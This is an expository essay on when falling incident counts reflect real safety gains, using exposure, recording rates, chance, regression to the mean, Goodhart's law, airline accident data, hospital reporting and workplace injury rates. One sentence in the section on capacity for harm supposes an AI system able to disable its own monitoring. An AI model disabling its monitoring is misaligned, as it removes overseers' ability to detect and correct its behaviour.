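# When falling incident counts show that safety has improved, and when they mislead

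## What a count of incidents measures

An incident count is the number of harmful events of one kind, such as killings, air crashes, injuries at work or failures of AI systems, that a dataset lists for a given period. Police forces, regulators, companies and researchers publish such counts. A count can fall because things have become safer, which is how people commonly interpret a fall, but it can also fall because people do less of the dangerous activity, victims or staff stop reporting, an official narrows the definition of an incident, or an armed group chooses to pause its attacks for some months. Simple arithmetic helps to tell these causes apart.

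### Exposure, hazard and recording

*Exposure* is how much of the risky activity took place: flights, hours worked, miles driven, runs of a software agent. The *hazard rate* is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The *recording rate* is the share of those events that end up in the dataset. Then

**recorded count = exposure × hazard rate × recording rate**

This holds by definition, so any argument has to be about the values. The recording rate is itself a product of chances. Somebody has to notice the event, somebody who noticed it has to report it, and whoever keeps the dataset has to accept the report under the *inclusion rule*, the definition or threshold that decides whether an event counts. (The identity assumes that nobody enters invented or duplicate events. Where people do, the recording rate can rise above 100%.)

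Suppose the three factors move like this from one year to the next:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (units) | 1,000 | 2,000 | +100% |
| Hazard rate (events per unit) | 0.10 | 0.12 | +20% |
| Events that happened | 100 | 240 | +140% |
| Recording rate | 50% | 15% | −70% |
| Recorded count | 50 | 36 | −28% |

An incident count can fall while the number of events rises, even if nobody lies. Suppose that in year 1 there are 100 events, of which staff notice 80 and report 60, and the keepers of the dataset accept 50. In year 2 there are 240 events, but the activity has outgrown the people watching it, so staff notice 120 and report 48, and the keepers accept 36. The count has fallen by 28% while the number of events has more than doubled, because a smaller share got through each stage and these reductions multiply.

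Dividing by exposure, the standard advice, makes the result more misleading here. The recorded count per unit of exposure falls from 0.050 to 0.018, an apparent improvement of 64%, although each unit of activity has become 20% more dangerous. Adding exposure data to the count gives only the product of the hazard rate and the recording rate. Separating the two requires an *independent measure*, a second source on the same harm that does not share the first one's reporters or incentives. Without one, an analyst can still calculate how far the recording rate would have to have fallen to explain the whole apparent improvement. In the example, a constant hazard rate of 0.10 would have produced 200 events in year 2, so a recording rate of 18% would account for the whole fall. The analyst can then investigate how incidents were reported and recorded to judge whether a drop from 50% to 18% is plausible.

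An incident count can also make safety look worse when both safety and reporting have improved. Suppose exposure is 1,000 units in both years, the hazard rate falls from 0.10 to 0.06, and a new reporting system raises the recording rate from 30% to 80%. Events fall from 100 to 60, but the recorded count rises from 30 to 48.

When Orlando Wilson reorganised Chicago's police, reported thefts of less than $50 rose sharply. Wilson had predicted the rise because he was also changing how the police kept records. The American social psychologist Donald Campbell (1969) reproduced the city's figures for 1942 to 1962 in *Reforms as Experiments*. They show that reported homicides hardly changed, probably because police are much less likely to leave a homicide unrecorded than a small theft, so homicide recording had much less room to improve. Campbell warned that new managers often introduce new record-keeping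 together with new policies, which makes the effects of the two impossible to separate.

A change in who records incidents can affect the count as much as a change in policy. In *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, Campbell and Ross note that recorded suicides in Prussia rose by 20% between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over recording them from the local police. They add that exposure is often estimated. Analysts of American road deaths calculated miles driven from petrol sales, assuming a fixed number of miles per gallon. If drivers switch to engines that use more petrol per mile, petrol sales and estimated mileage rise, so the death rate per mile appears to fall even if deaths and actual mileage stay the same.

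Even a careful comparison of incident counts can support opposite conclusions if it lacks a measure of exposure, such as hours worked. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a textbook chapter on reporting systems, gives American railway data for 1997 to 2000. Employees on duty suffered 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries, or one death for every 284 injuries. Contractors suffered 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries, or one death for every 47 injuries (the chapter prints 77, which does not match its own counts). Contractors may do more lethal work, or they may be slower to report nonfatal injuries for fear of losing the contract. The counts are consistent with both explanations, and without hours worked they do not show which group ran the greater risk.

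Researchers can separate the hazard rate from the recording rate, but it takes a lot of work. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, praised a study by the Danish criminologist Berl Kutchinsky of the fall in reported sex crimes in Denmark after the country lifted its restrictions on pornography. Reports could have fallen because citizens had become more tolerant and complained less, or because the police had become more tolerant, so Kutchinsky examined how the attitudes of both groups had changed. He concluded that a change in reporting could not explain the drop in reported child molestation, and that the crime itself had become rarer.

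### Chance, and the year after a bad year

Counts also vary by chance, even when all three factors stay the same. The usual model is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently and at a constant average rate. With an average of λ, the probability of exactly *k* events is λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!, and the standard deviation is the square root of λ. If the average is 20 a year, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and about 96% of years will have a count from 12 to 29.

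Now suppose a count falls from 20 to 12 with equal exposure and equal recording. That is a fall of 40%, and a press office would certainly announce it. To test it, take the 32 events together. If the underlying rate did not change, each of them was as likely to land in one year as in the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 12 heads or fewer in 32 tosses is about 0.108. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided split in the other direction, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.22: if nothing had changed, luck alone would still produce a gap this wide more than a fifth of the time. The second count would have had to be 8 or lower to get under the customary threshold of 0.05. With ten times as many events the same proportional fall, from 200 to 120, has a p-value of around 0.00001. (If exposure differs between the years, the coin is weighted accordingly. A year with twice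 the exposure should attract two thirds of the events.)

A p-value of 0.22 is not evidence that safety stayed the same, because with so few events the test would miss a real 40% improvement more than half the time. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent, but incidents tend to cluster, as when one feud leads to several killings or one faulty part causes several crashes. Clustering makes counts vary more than the Poisson model allows, so the true p-value is higher than the calculated one. Campbell and Ross raise a related problem with longer series, where neighbouring periods share the same disturbances and ordinary tests therefore produce too many significant differences.

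Counts also tend to fall after an unusually bad year even when nothing has been done, an effect called *regression to the mean*. If ten districts each average 20 incidents a year and differ only by luck, the worst of the ten will have about 27 in a typical year. When the authorities send help there, the district can expect 20 the next year, a fall of about a quarter that would have happened without the help. The same thing happens over time in a single place, because people tend to act after an unusually high count, which is partly due to bad luck that probably won't repeat itself.

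Campbell and Ross studied a campaign against speeding in Connecticut. Road deaths reached 324 in 1955, a record for the decade. Two days before Christmas the governor, Abraham Ribicoff, announced that every driver convicted of speeding would lose their licence for at least 30 days. In the first half of 1956 licence suspensions for speeding rose from 231 to 5,398, and by the end of the year deaths had fallen to 284. Ribicoff claimed 40 lives saved, a reduction of 12.3%.

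By the coin-toss test, a fall from 324 to 284 deaths has a p-value of about 0.11, and the true value should be higher because one crash can kill several people. The longer series weakened the claim further, since the drop after the crackdown was less than half the size of the jump just before it. The combined death rate of four neighbouring states, where Ribicoff had no authority, also fell in 1956, and Rhode Island's fell by more than Connecticut's. Regression to the mean and luck could explain the data up to that point. But in 1957, 1958 and 1959 Connecticut's rate kept falling while Rhode Island's rose again, and regression after one bad year cannot easily explain a gap that widens for three more. The most powerful statistical comparison with the other states gave a one-tailed p-value between 0.05 and 0.07. Campbell and Ross found a sustained downward trend but no unequivocal proof of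 its cause. A year later Campbell went slightly further, concluding that the crackdown had had some effect beyond regression.

He also advised officials who need to show a success, whether or not they have earned it, to start the programme in the very worst year and the very worst place. An honest official can do the opposite, and either wait a year or two before starting or choose a problem that has been bad for a long time.

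### When the count is zero

Rare events raise the same difficulty in an extreme form. Donald Wheeler notes in *Working with Rare Events* (2011) that there is nothing to count until an event happens, and many periods will show zero. A zero is informative only in proportion to the number of trials behind it. If each trial has a probability *p* of an event, the chance of no events in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of no events solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. It is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

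In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this *rule of three*. They credit it to the statistician James Hanley and recommend it for more than 30 trials. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can rule out a death rate above 1% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.9%. Showing with the same confidence that an event is rarer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials in which it never occurs.

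The rule assumes that every event is recorded. If only 15% of events are, then a dataset with no events in n trials limits the hazard rate multiplied by the recording rate to 3/n, which limits the hazard rate itself to 20/n. An organisation with that recording rate therefore needs nearly seven times as many trials with no recorded event to support the same claim.

Statisticians have two complaints about the 3/n rule. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the rule becomes more pessimistic when people combine several of its bounds. Suppose a machine has ten independent parts and each has run 1,000 times without failing. Adding ten bounds of 0.3% gives a failure risk of up to 3%, yet the ten clean records taken together limit the total to about 0.3%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects that the rule ignores everything known beforehand.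 It argues for starting with an explicit estimate based on similar cases and updating it with the clean run, and warns that deliberately cautious bounds can lead to bad decisions later. That approach is sound where similar cases exist, but for a new kind of system the prior estimate may be little more than opinion, while anybody can check 3/n.

Many organisations try to make up for the shortage of events by counting *near misses*, which could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are far more common, so chance affects their count less. But how many are recorded depends almost entirely on whether staff choose to report them, and their causes may differ from those of serious accidents. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* describes an analysis of confidential reports from Scottish railways in which technical faults made up 21% of the causes of near misses but only 1% of the causes of unsafe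 acts by staff. The chapter treats this as a reason to doubt whether one level of incident can be used to predict another, and calls for more research.

### When the count becomes a target

In the cases so far, the recording rate drifted or jumped for reasons unrelated to what anyone wanted the count to show. Once someone's job or budget depends on the count, what they want it to show also affects the recording rate. The two best-known statements of this problem date from the 1970s.

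Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's work on monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes the experience of running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Earlier work, including some of Goodhart's own, had found a fairly stable relationship between the quantity of money and movements in output and prices, as *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts. Relationships of this kind broke down when policymakers tried to steer by them. In the 1975 wording that Takeda and Ueda quote, Goodhart's law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". His later account, *Goodhart's Law* (2018), describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line at a conference in Sydney. He had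 noticed that the worst breakdowns seemed to come in the very measures that the authorities had chosen as targets.

Campbell's version concerns public statistics directly. He wrote in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to falsify it become, and the more likely the indicator is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

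An incident count tracks events well as long as the share of events that get recorded holds steady, even if that share is only a third. A bonus for a lower count makes the share likely to fall, because it gives everyone involved in recording a reason to leave events out. An inspector can look less hard, a supervisor can suggest that a cut finger hardly needs a form, and a clerk can file an assault under a heading that nobody publishes. The bonus may also prompt real safety measures. But halving the recording rate lowers the published count about as much as halving the hazard rate does, and it may take one conversation rather than years and new equipment.

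Campbell's examples come mostly from places where such shortcuts were open. Some American police departments were under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they solve. Officers could improve it by not recording a complaint, or by delaying the paperwork until they had solved the case, and no independent record of complaints existed to expose them. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that some burglars earned lighter sentences by confessing to a string of unsolved break-ins, some of which they had probably not committed. In Texarkana, a school experiment paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers. Seidman and Couzens's *Getting the Crime Rate Down* applies the argument to crime statistics generally. Researchers had liked such administrative records because measuring supposedly did not alter them, but the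 paper maintains that this was never true of police figures.

The pressure can also push a count up, because the people who fill in the forms control the recording rate. Campbell thought Wilson had no real choice but to reform Chicago's records, because resentful patrolmen could otherwise have made crime appear to surge by starting to write down the complaints they had been ignoring.

These laws describe a pressure to distort counts, and some counts resist it better than others. Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and noted that the American census and the cost-of-living index had both stayed relatively free of distortion. He suspected that outside scrutiny made much of the difference, since an external evaluator had exposed the Texarkana contractors. A count can serve as a target for a long time if the events are hard to hide and the people who keep it gain nothing from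 a low figure. Suspicion is warranted as soon as a bonus depends on a count that managers compile about themselves, using events that only their own staff witness.

A count can also fall, with no change in how each category is recorded, because harm has shifted from a form that people count to one that they do not. This is called *displacement*. After the Connecticut crackdown, speeding made up a smaller share of recorded traffic violations. This probably meant slower driving, but Campbell and Ross allow that police and prosecutors may also have begun charging speeders with milder offences. At the same time, arrests for driving on a suspended licence, almost unknown before, rose to between 4% and 6% of suspensions.

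### Harm done and capacity for harm

A fall in incidents reflects a real drop in the hazard rate if exposure is steady, an independent source confirms the recording, and the counts are too large for chance to explain the fall. Even then, the people or machines behind the harm may still be able to do as much damage as before.

If an armed group that kills 300 people a month cuts that to 100 on its leaders' orders, the change saves 200 lives a month. But if the group has kept its members, weapons, income and chain of command, its leaders can order a return to 300. If the police had instead arrested two thirds of its gunmen, the monthly counts might be the same, but the group would find it much harder to resume killing at the old rate. The hazard rate depends on how much harm the group can do and how much of that ability it chooses to use, and a count of killings measures only the combined result.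 A *tactical truce* is a period in which an armed group holds back for some gain while keeping the ability to resume, as El Salvador's gangs did in 2012.

The capacity for harm also matters where nobody intends any. A chemical plant may halve its minor injuries with better gloves and handrails while still storing the same quantity of toxic gas behind the same ageing valve. Overlooking that capacity is most serious when harms are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few very large events account for most of the total, because years of low counts can pass before an event that does more harm than all the earlier incidents combined. Similarly, an AI system that could disable its own monitoring but has not yet had occasion to do so adds nothing to an incident count.

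Evidence about the capacity for harm has to come from sources other than the count, such as arms inventories and membership estimates, engineers' inspections of the valve, or tests under conditions a system has not yet met in use. This evidence and the count can disagree and both be right, because the count covers only the harm that happened under the conditions of the period. Projecting the count forward assumes that those conditions will last, and a truce lasts only as long as both sides find it worth keeping.

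## Commercial airline accidents: a fall that stands up to checking

Airlines had one accident for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for every 760,000 in 2025. These figures come from *The Safety Paradox* by Searle (2026), director of safety at the International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body of more than 370 airlines. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, down about 65% from 3.72 per million in 2005.

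Accident rates have fallen in stages. Writing as an official of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, Hart (2004) noted in *Stuck on a Plateau* that the worldwide rate of fatal accidents had dropped for about 30 years and had then been "stubbornly constant" for many more. Improvement later resumed. In IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), the five-year average for all accidents fell from 1.97 per million flights in 2012–2016 to 1.26 in 2017–2021, and has since stayed between 1.25 and 1.31.

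The latest fall in the five-year average, from 1.31 to 1.27, could be due to chance, although IATA presents it as further progress. The two averages share four of their five years, so the difference comes entirely from dropping 2020 and adding 2025. With about 220 accidents in five years, chance alone gives the average a standard deviation of about 7%, and the fall is only 3%. The large improvement came before about 2021.

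### Checking the fall

The raw count would be a poor guide to safety. Accidents fell from 54 in 2019 to 34 in 2020 because the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Flights fell further, from 46.8 million to 22.2 million, so the accident rate rose from 1.15 to 1.51 per million flights. A coin-flip test weighted for the number of flights gives this rise a p-value of about 0.2, so it may have been luck. Exposure is unusually easy to measure in commercial aviation because airlines publish schedules and file a plan for each flight. Analysts can count flights directly instead of estimating exposure from petrol sales, as with American road mileage.

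The inclusion rule is also fairly strict. IATA counts commercial passenger and cargo flights by aircraft with a maximum take-off weight of at least 5,700 kg. It leaves out executive jets, piston aircraft, test flights and military transport. An event on a qualifying flight is an accident if the aircraft suffers major structural damage or somebody dies. The damage must make the aircraft a write-off, or cost more than $1 million or 10% of its reserve value to repair, whichever is lower. Deaths count if the victims were on board, or if the aircraft, a part of it or its jet blast hit them. (The published wording requires every criterion at once, but 43 of the 51 accidents in 2025 killed nobody, so damage and death must be alternatives.)

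IATA has not adjusted the $1 million damage threshold for inflation since 2005. As repair prices rise, lighter damage meets the threshold and pushes the accident count up, but the accident rate has still fallen.

Revisions are a bigger worry. An earlier IATA fact sheet listed 30 accidents for 2023, a rate of 0.80, while the current edition lists 42, a rate of 1.16. Comparing the old figure for 2023 with the new one for 2025 gives a 65% rise in the rate, but the current edition shows a rise of 14%. IATA widened its definition in 2023 to include accidents that kill people only on the ground or in another aircraft, and revised it again in 2025. The first change cannot explain the 12 extra accidents, since both editions list one fatal accident for 2023. The figures for 2019 to 2022 hardly changed, so either information about 2023 arrived late or IATA applied its latest criteria only to recent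 years. If the information arrived late, the count for 2025 will probably grow too. The same proportional increase as for 2023 would raise the 2025 rate to about 1.9, still only half the rate of 2005.

The fall is unlikely to be the result of airlines hiding more accidents. At the 2005 rate, the 38.7 million flights in 2025 would have produced 144 accidents, and IATA lists 51. For the hazard rate to have stayed the same, about 93 accidents would have to be missing from the list, each with a death or expensive structural damage. Passengers, airport staff, insurers and repair firms would all have to keep quiet. IATA gives the date, airline and aircraft model of each accident it lists, so any journalist or rival can look for omissions.

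Accidents that cause damage but no deaths are easier to hide than fatal ones, so if airlines had begun to hide them, the rate for all accidents should have fallen faster than the rate for fatal accidents. Between 2012–2016 and 2021–2025, the rate for all accidents fell by 36%. The rate for fatal accidents fell by 37.5%, from one per 3.5 million flights to one per 5.6 million. The two falls are this close partly by luck, because there were only about 30 fatal accidents in the later period, but there is no sign here of growing concealment.

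Governments, rather than airlines, are responsible for investigating accidents under rules annexed to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. Many investigations remain unfinished. Investigators had completed final reports on only 127 of the 203 accidents from 2019 to 2023, or 63%, and in Africa the share was 19%. A missing report can leave the cause of a crash unknown, but IATA still counts the crash.

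IATA's members benefit from a good safety record, so it matters whether people outside the association find the same trend. Hart's trend comes from Boeing's statistics. Oster and Zorn (1989), in *Incident Data and Aviation Safety*, used American government accident files and found that accident and fatality rates were 42% to 55% lower in 1979–1987 than in 1970–1978. Walker, in *Redefining the Incidents to Learn From*, cites the European regulator's finding that 2010 was the first year without a fatal commercial accident in European aviation. These sources cover other periods and places, so they support the long decline but don't confirm IATA's figures for each year.

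A shift from turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines) to jets cannot by itself explain the fall in the overall accident rate. In 2025 jets had 1.03 accidents per million flights and turboprops had 4.08, so such a shift would lower the overall rate even if neither type became safer. But at 2025's rates, turboprops would have had to make nearly nine in ten flights in 2005 to produce that year's overall rate, and jets already made most flights by then.

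The improvement also has known technical causes. Walker thinks probably no other invention has improved aviation safety as much as the flight recorder. When Comet jets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators had very little data. David Warren, an Australian scientist, then developed a device that stored cockpit speech and instrument readings on steel wire. Recorders let investigators find the cause of a crash, and manufacturers and airlines can then remove that cause from other aircraft. Britain and the United States made flight data recorders compulsory in the 1960s, so their introduction cannot explain the fall since 2005. But recorders have improved, from five kinds of measurement recorded on a Boeing 707 in 1958 to 2,200 on a Boeing 787 in 2009. IATA credits the recent fall to technology, training and better safety management, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

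### Deaths are a noisier measure

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights (millions) | 36.1 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Accidents | 42 | 54 | 51 |
| Accidents per million flights | 1.16 | 1.42 | 1.32 |
| Fatal accidents | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Deaths on board | 72 | 244 | 394 |

In 2025 the accident rate fell by 7%, but deaths on board rose by 61%. Two crashes caused 77% of those deaths. An Air India Boeing 787 crashed in Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board, and an American regional jet collided with a helicopter near Washington, killing 64 people on the jet.

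The number of deaths depends on how many people happen to be on the few aircraft that crash. If crashes occur independently, the standard deviation of a year's deaths is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared death tolls. For 2025 that is about 255, or 65% of the year's 394 deaths, so a year with 150 deaths could easily have the same underlying risk. The standard deviation for the 51 accidents is about 7, or 14%. Even the accident rate varies too much by chance for most comparisons of neighbouring years. The fall from 2024 to 2025, for example, has a p-value of about 0.7.

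IATA also calculates a "fatality risk", which adds up the share of people on board who died in each accident and divides by the number of flights. A crash that kills everyone on board counts the same whatever the aircraft's size, but the measure still depends on a handful of crashes, and it rose from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights in 2025. The accident rate is steadier because it includes many minor events. The most common type in 2025 was the tail strike, in which the rear of the aircraft scrapes the runway, and none of the nine tail strikes killed anyone. The five-year rate of fatal accidents is probably the best compromise for measuring the risk of dying.

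### Why more reports can be good news

An accident usually requires several defences to fail together. Hart points out that each failure alone tends to be harmless, so staff rarely report it, and after a crash they often say that everyone knew about the problem. He says American workers kept quiet because they feared punishment by their employer or the regulator, exposure in the press, criminal prosecution, and lawsuits. He thought lawsuits were perhaps the biggest deterrent.

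The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976, is meant to remove some of these fears. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before releasing anything. Federal rules bar the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes, which the system excludes. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can also avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days, provided the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years.

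If such protection works, near-miss reports can rise while near misses fall, because crews report a larger share of them and airlines fix some of the problems the reports reveal.

A change in how errors are recorded can greatly alter an incident count, as happened in American air traffic control. Controllers used to decide for themselves whether to report that they had let two aircraft get too close. The FAA then introduced a program, which controllers called the "snitch patch", that automatically recorded such errors at the centres handling aircraft between airports. Oster and Zorn recount that total recorded errors rose from 723 in 1983 to 1,888 in 1984. They rose from 429 to 1,497 at the centres with the program, but only from 292 to 388 at airport facilities, where controllers still filed their own reports. This contrast suggests that the change in recording was the main cause of the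 increase. Controllers also responded to the program by keeping aircraft much further apart than the rules required.

A rise in reports can still mean more danger. Reports to IATA of GPS spoofing, in which false signals give an aircraft the wrong position, rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of jamming rose by 67%. IATA treats this as a real increase in interference. An airline that sees its reports rise has to find out whether incidents have become more common or crews are reporting a larger share of them.

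### Incident reports in English hospitals

Data from English hospitals can help test whether organisations that report more incidents are safer. Since 2003 the National Reporting and Learning System has collected staff reports of events that harmed a patient or could have done so. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) compared reporting rates at all the acute hospitals in England with other data on the same hospitals. Rates rose steadily over the 18 months analysed. Hospitals with higher rates had better results on safety culture in the national staff survey, and better risk-management ratings from the body that handles negligence claims. Reporting rates had no apparent association with mortality after adjustment for the mix of patients.

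One possible explanation for the lack of a link with mortality was that the system was new and staff reported too few incidents. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, repeated the comparison after reporting had grown to about a million incidents a year. They collected 5.9 million reports from 148 hospital trusts, the organisations that run English hospitals, and used those from 2011 to compare trusts. The median trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. They again found no association with mortality, and none with patient satisfaction. Using regression, they estimated that a trust with 10% more deaths than expected would file between 0.35 fewer and 0.25 more reports per 100 admissions, so a strong link is unlikely.

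In the staff survey, trusts had higher reporting rates where staff said that their employer encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26), and lower rates where staff said that it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). The share of staff who had seen an incident in the past month had no significant correlation with the reporting rate. These links are weak, but they suggest that the rate depends more on willingness to report than on how many incidents staff witness. According to the paper's abstract, trusts with more reports also faced fewer legal claims. In its tables, however, that correlation is not statistically significant, and trusts that reported more incidents involving actual harm faced more claims.

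The two studies support the idea that a high reporting rate goes with a more open culture. Neither shows whether reporting saves lives. Hospitals may report more because they are more dangerous or because they are more open, and the two effects can cancel out when researchers compare hospitals. Overall mortality is also a blunt measure, because most hospital deaths do not result from errors. Howell and colleagues conclude that regulators should not use reporting rates to judge safety. They cite an earlier check of case notes, which found that the reporting system had picked up only 5% of the errors that harmed patients. At that rate, a hospital could double its reports of harmful errors by recording one in ten.

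Changes to reporting rules can also affect the figures. In June 2010 the health service made it compulsory to report deaths from safety incidents. *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England* compares the spring quarter of that year with the same quarter of 2012. All incident reports rose by 17%, while reported deaths rose by 30%, from 698 to 912. Because deaths were the only category with a new legal duty to report, their larger rise looks more like better recording than a sudden increase in fatal errors.

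### New hazards when accidents are rare

The airline accident rate is good evidence about the past, but a new danger can take years to show up in it. Oster and Zorn imagine that growing reliance on backup systems raises the chance of an accident from one in three million flights to one in two million. With 2025 traffic, that would mean about 19 accidents a year instead of 13. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, analysts would need worldwide data from about six years before the change and six years after it. An airline with 500,000 flights a year would go from one accident every six years to one every four. By the rule of three, the airline would need six years without an accident just to rule out a rate above one in a million flights.

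Airlines therefore monitor ordinary flights. Besides the crash-proof recorder, many aircraft carry a *quick access recorder*, which in some models stores more than 2,000 kinds of measurement for over 30 days. Software can then pick out flights that went outside set limits, for example by approaching too fast, even if the landing was uneventful. The recorder captures these events whether or not the pilots report them, so it provides an independent check on voluntary reports.

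Such measurements are useful warnings only if they are connected with accidents, and Walker notes that in many cases nobody has formally tested the connection. The British figures he gives for 2000 to 2009 show how hard safety data can be to interpret. No one died on British passenger flights in aircraft above 5.7 tonnes, while recorded safety occurrences, most of them minor, rose by 20%. Walker takes this as a sign that the industry may have been close to relying on luck, but flights may have increased or crews may have become more willing to report occurrences. If recorder data from the same flights had shown no increase in risky approaches or hard landings per flight, more flying or better reporting would be the more likely explanation.

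## Workplace injury rates and the disasters they did not foresee

American private employers recorded 4.6 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers in 2005, down from 4.8 in 2004. It was the third fall in a row, and Elaine Chao, the Secretary of Labor, announced that injuries were at an all-time low. Garrett Brown, a safety inspector in California, questioned such figures in EHS Today's *Taking a closer look* (2007). In March 2005, eight months after BP's refinery in Texas City reported its best injury rate ever, an explosion there killed 15 people.

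Companies usually measure injuries by the *total recordable incident rate* (TRIR):

**TRIR = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked**

The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. The TRIR is therefore roughly the percentage of workers who suffer a recordable injury in a year. A company with 3 injuries in 350,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.71. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American regulator, defines a work injury or illness as recordable if it causes death, loss of consciousness, days off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job, or if it needs medical treatment beyond first aid.

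The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is adjusted for hours worked, so it is the product of how often workers are injured per hour and the share of those injuries that is recorded. Companies use it to choose contractors, compare projects and judge managers, and it can affect their insurance premiums.

### How much of the rate is chance

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, argue that companies almost never work enough hours for such comparisons. They treat each hour worked as a trial that either produces an injury or does not, and use the Poisson distribution to put a 95% confidence interval around the TRIR. For events this rare, their formula for a company with *k* injuries simplifies to

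k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k + 0.96)

which is then multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked. One injury in 200,000 hours gives 2.92 ± 2.74, so a company that would report a TRIR of 1.00 can only claim a rate between 0.18 and 5.66. If it has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, the interval becomes 0.55 to 7.29, and the doubling could easily be luck.

Larger companies have the same problem. In the paper's example, Company B has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours and Company C has 24 in 6 million. Their rates are 1.43 and 0.80, so B looks nearly twice as dangerous. The intervals are 0.69 to 2.95 for B and 0.54 to 1.19 for C. C's interval starts slightly below B's, but Hallowell and colleagues say it fits entirely within B's and call the two records indistinguishable for that reason. Overlap wouldn't be enough to show this anyway, because two rates can differ significantly even when their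 intervals overlap.

The weighted coin-toss test still supports their conclusion. Company B worked 14% of the combined hours, so with equal hazard rates it should have had about 4.4 of the 31 injuries. It had 7, which gives a p-value of about 0.27. If both companies repeated these results for three years, the p-value would drop to about 0.04.

Stating a rate to one decimal place takes far more data. For a reported TRIR of 1.0 to mean a rate between 0.95 and 1.05, the margin of error must be 5%. The margin is about 1.96/√k for k injuries, so the company needs about 1,540 injuries. At a rate of 1.0, that many injuries take about 300 million hours to accumulate, or a year's work for over 150,000 people. A second decimal place takes 100 times as much data, about 30 billion hours.

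But few decisions need that much precision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the TRIR from 1.0 to 0.5, a company needs about 18 million hours of work, half before the change and half after it. A firm with 4,600 full-time workers works that many hours in two years. The paper's advice never to track internal performance with the TRIR is therefore too sweeping for large employers, though sound for a small contractor or a single project.

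Hallowell and colleagues also tested the rate on real data. Ten construction organisations gave them monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years. The paper puts the total at 3.26 trillion hours, which can't be right, because that would require about 109 million full-time workers. A total of 3.26 billion hours would require about 109,000, which is plausible.

For each organisation, the researchers fitted several statistical models to past rates, kept the one that fitted best and checked how well it predicted rates left out of the fitting. They then used simulation to estimate how much of the result was due to chance. They concluded that the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is 96% to 98% random, meaning that the best model predicted the observed rate in 2% to 4% of trials. Reasonable predictions required at least 100 months of data.

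The paper does not explain how close a prediction had to come to count as correct, so it is hard to judge how bad an accuracy of 2% to 4% is. An organisation with 11,000 workers and a TRIR of 1.0 averages about nine injuries a month. Someone who knew that average exactly would still guess a given month's number correctly only 13% of the time. Random variation from month to month is also a poor guide to the average. Even if chance causes all the variation at two sites of the same size, one that averages 90 injuries a month is more dangerous than one that averages nine.

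The same data showed no discernible association between the TRIR and deaths. The paper doesn't report the number of deaths or a confidence interval for the association, so a reader can't tell whether there is no link or one too weak to detect.

### Injuries that nobody records

Chance has little effect on the national rate because it covers millions of injuries. The rate depends heavily on the share of injuries that employers record, and they have strong reasons to keep that share low. Brown lists cheaper insurance, an advantage in bidding for contracts, and fewer visits from inspectors, who concentrate on workplaces with high rates. Bonuses for low rates add a personal motive. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target.

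Southern California Edison, an electricity company, under-reported injuries for seven years and had to return $35 million in safety bonuses to the state's utilities commission. According to the company's own inquiry, supervisors had contacted medical staff to influence treatment or change records, and managers had encouraged injured employees to use holiday time to recover. The consortium rebuilding the San Francisco Bay Bridge omitted 13 lost-time injuries from its log, including several that had required major surgery. State inspectors found that it had used cash incentives, reprisals and careful management of medical treatment to keep the numbers down.

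Much of this pressure affects whether an injury is classed as first aid, which is not recordable, or medical treatment, which is. For example, a cut is recordable if a doctor closes it with stitches but not if the doctor uses a plaster. Cooper (2023), in *Take with a large pinch of salt*, describes the distinction as a grey area that companies often exploit.

Such cases don't show how common the practice is. In 2005 OSHA reported that inspectors had found unrecorded injuries at five of 46 plants that did dangerous work but had very low injury rates. That is only 11% of a group chosen because its figures looked suspicious, but inspectors may have missed some injuries, since those that left no paperwork are hard to find.

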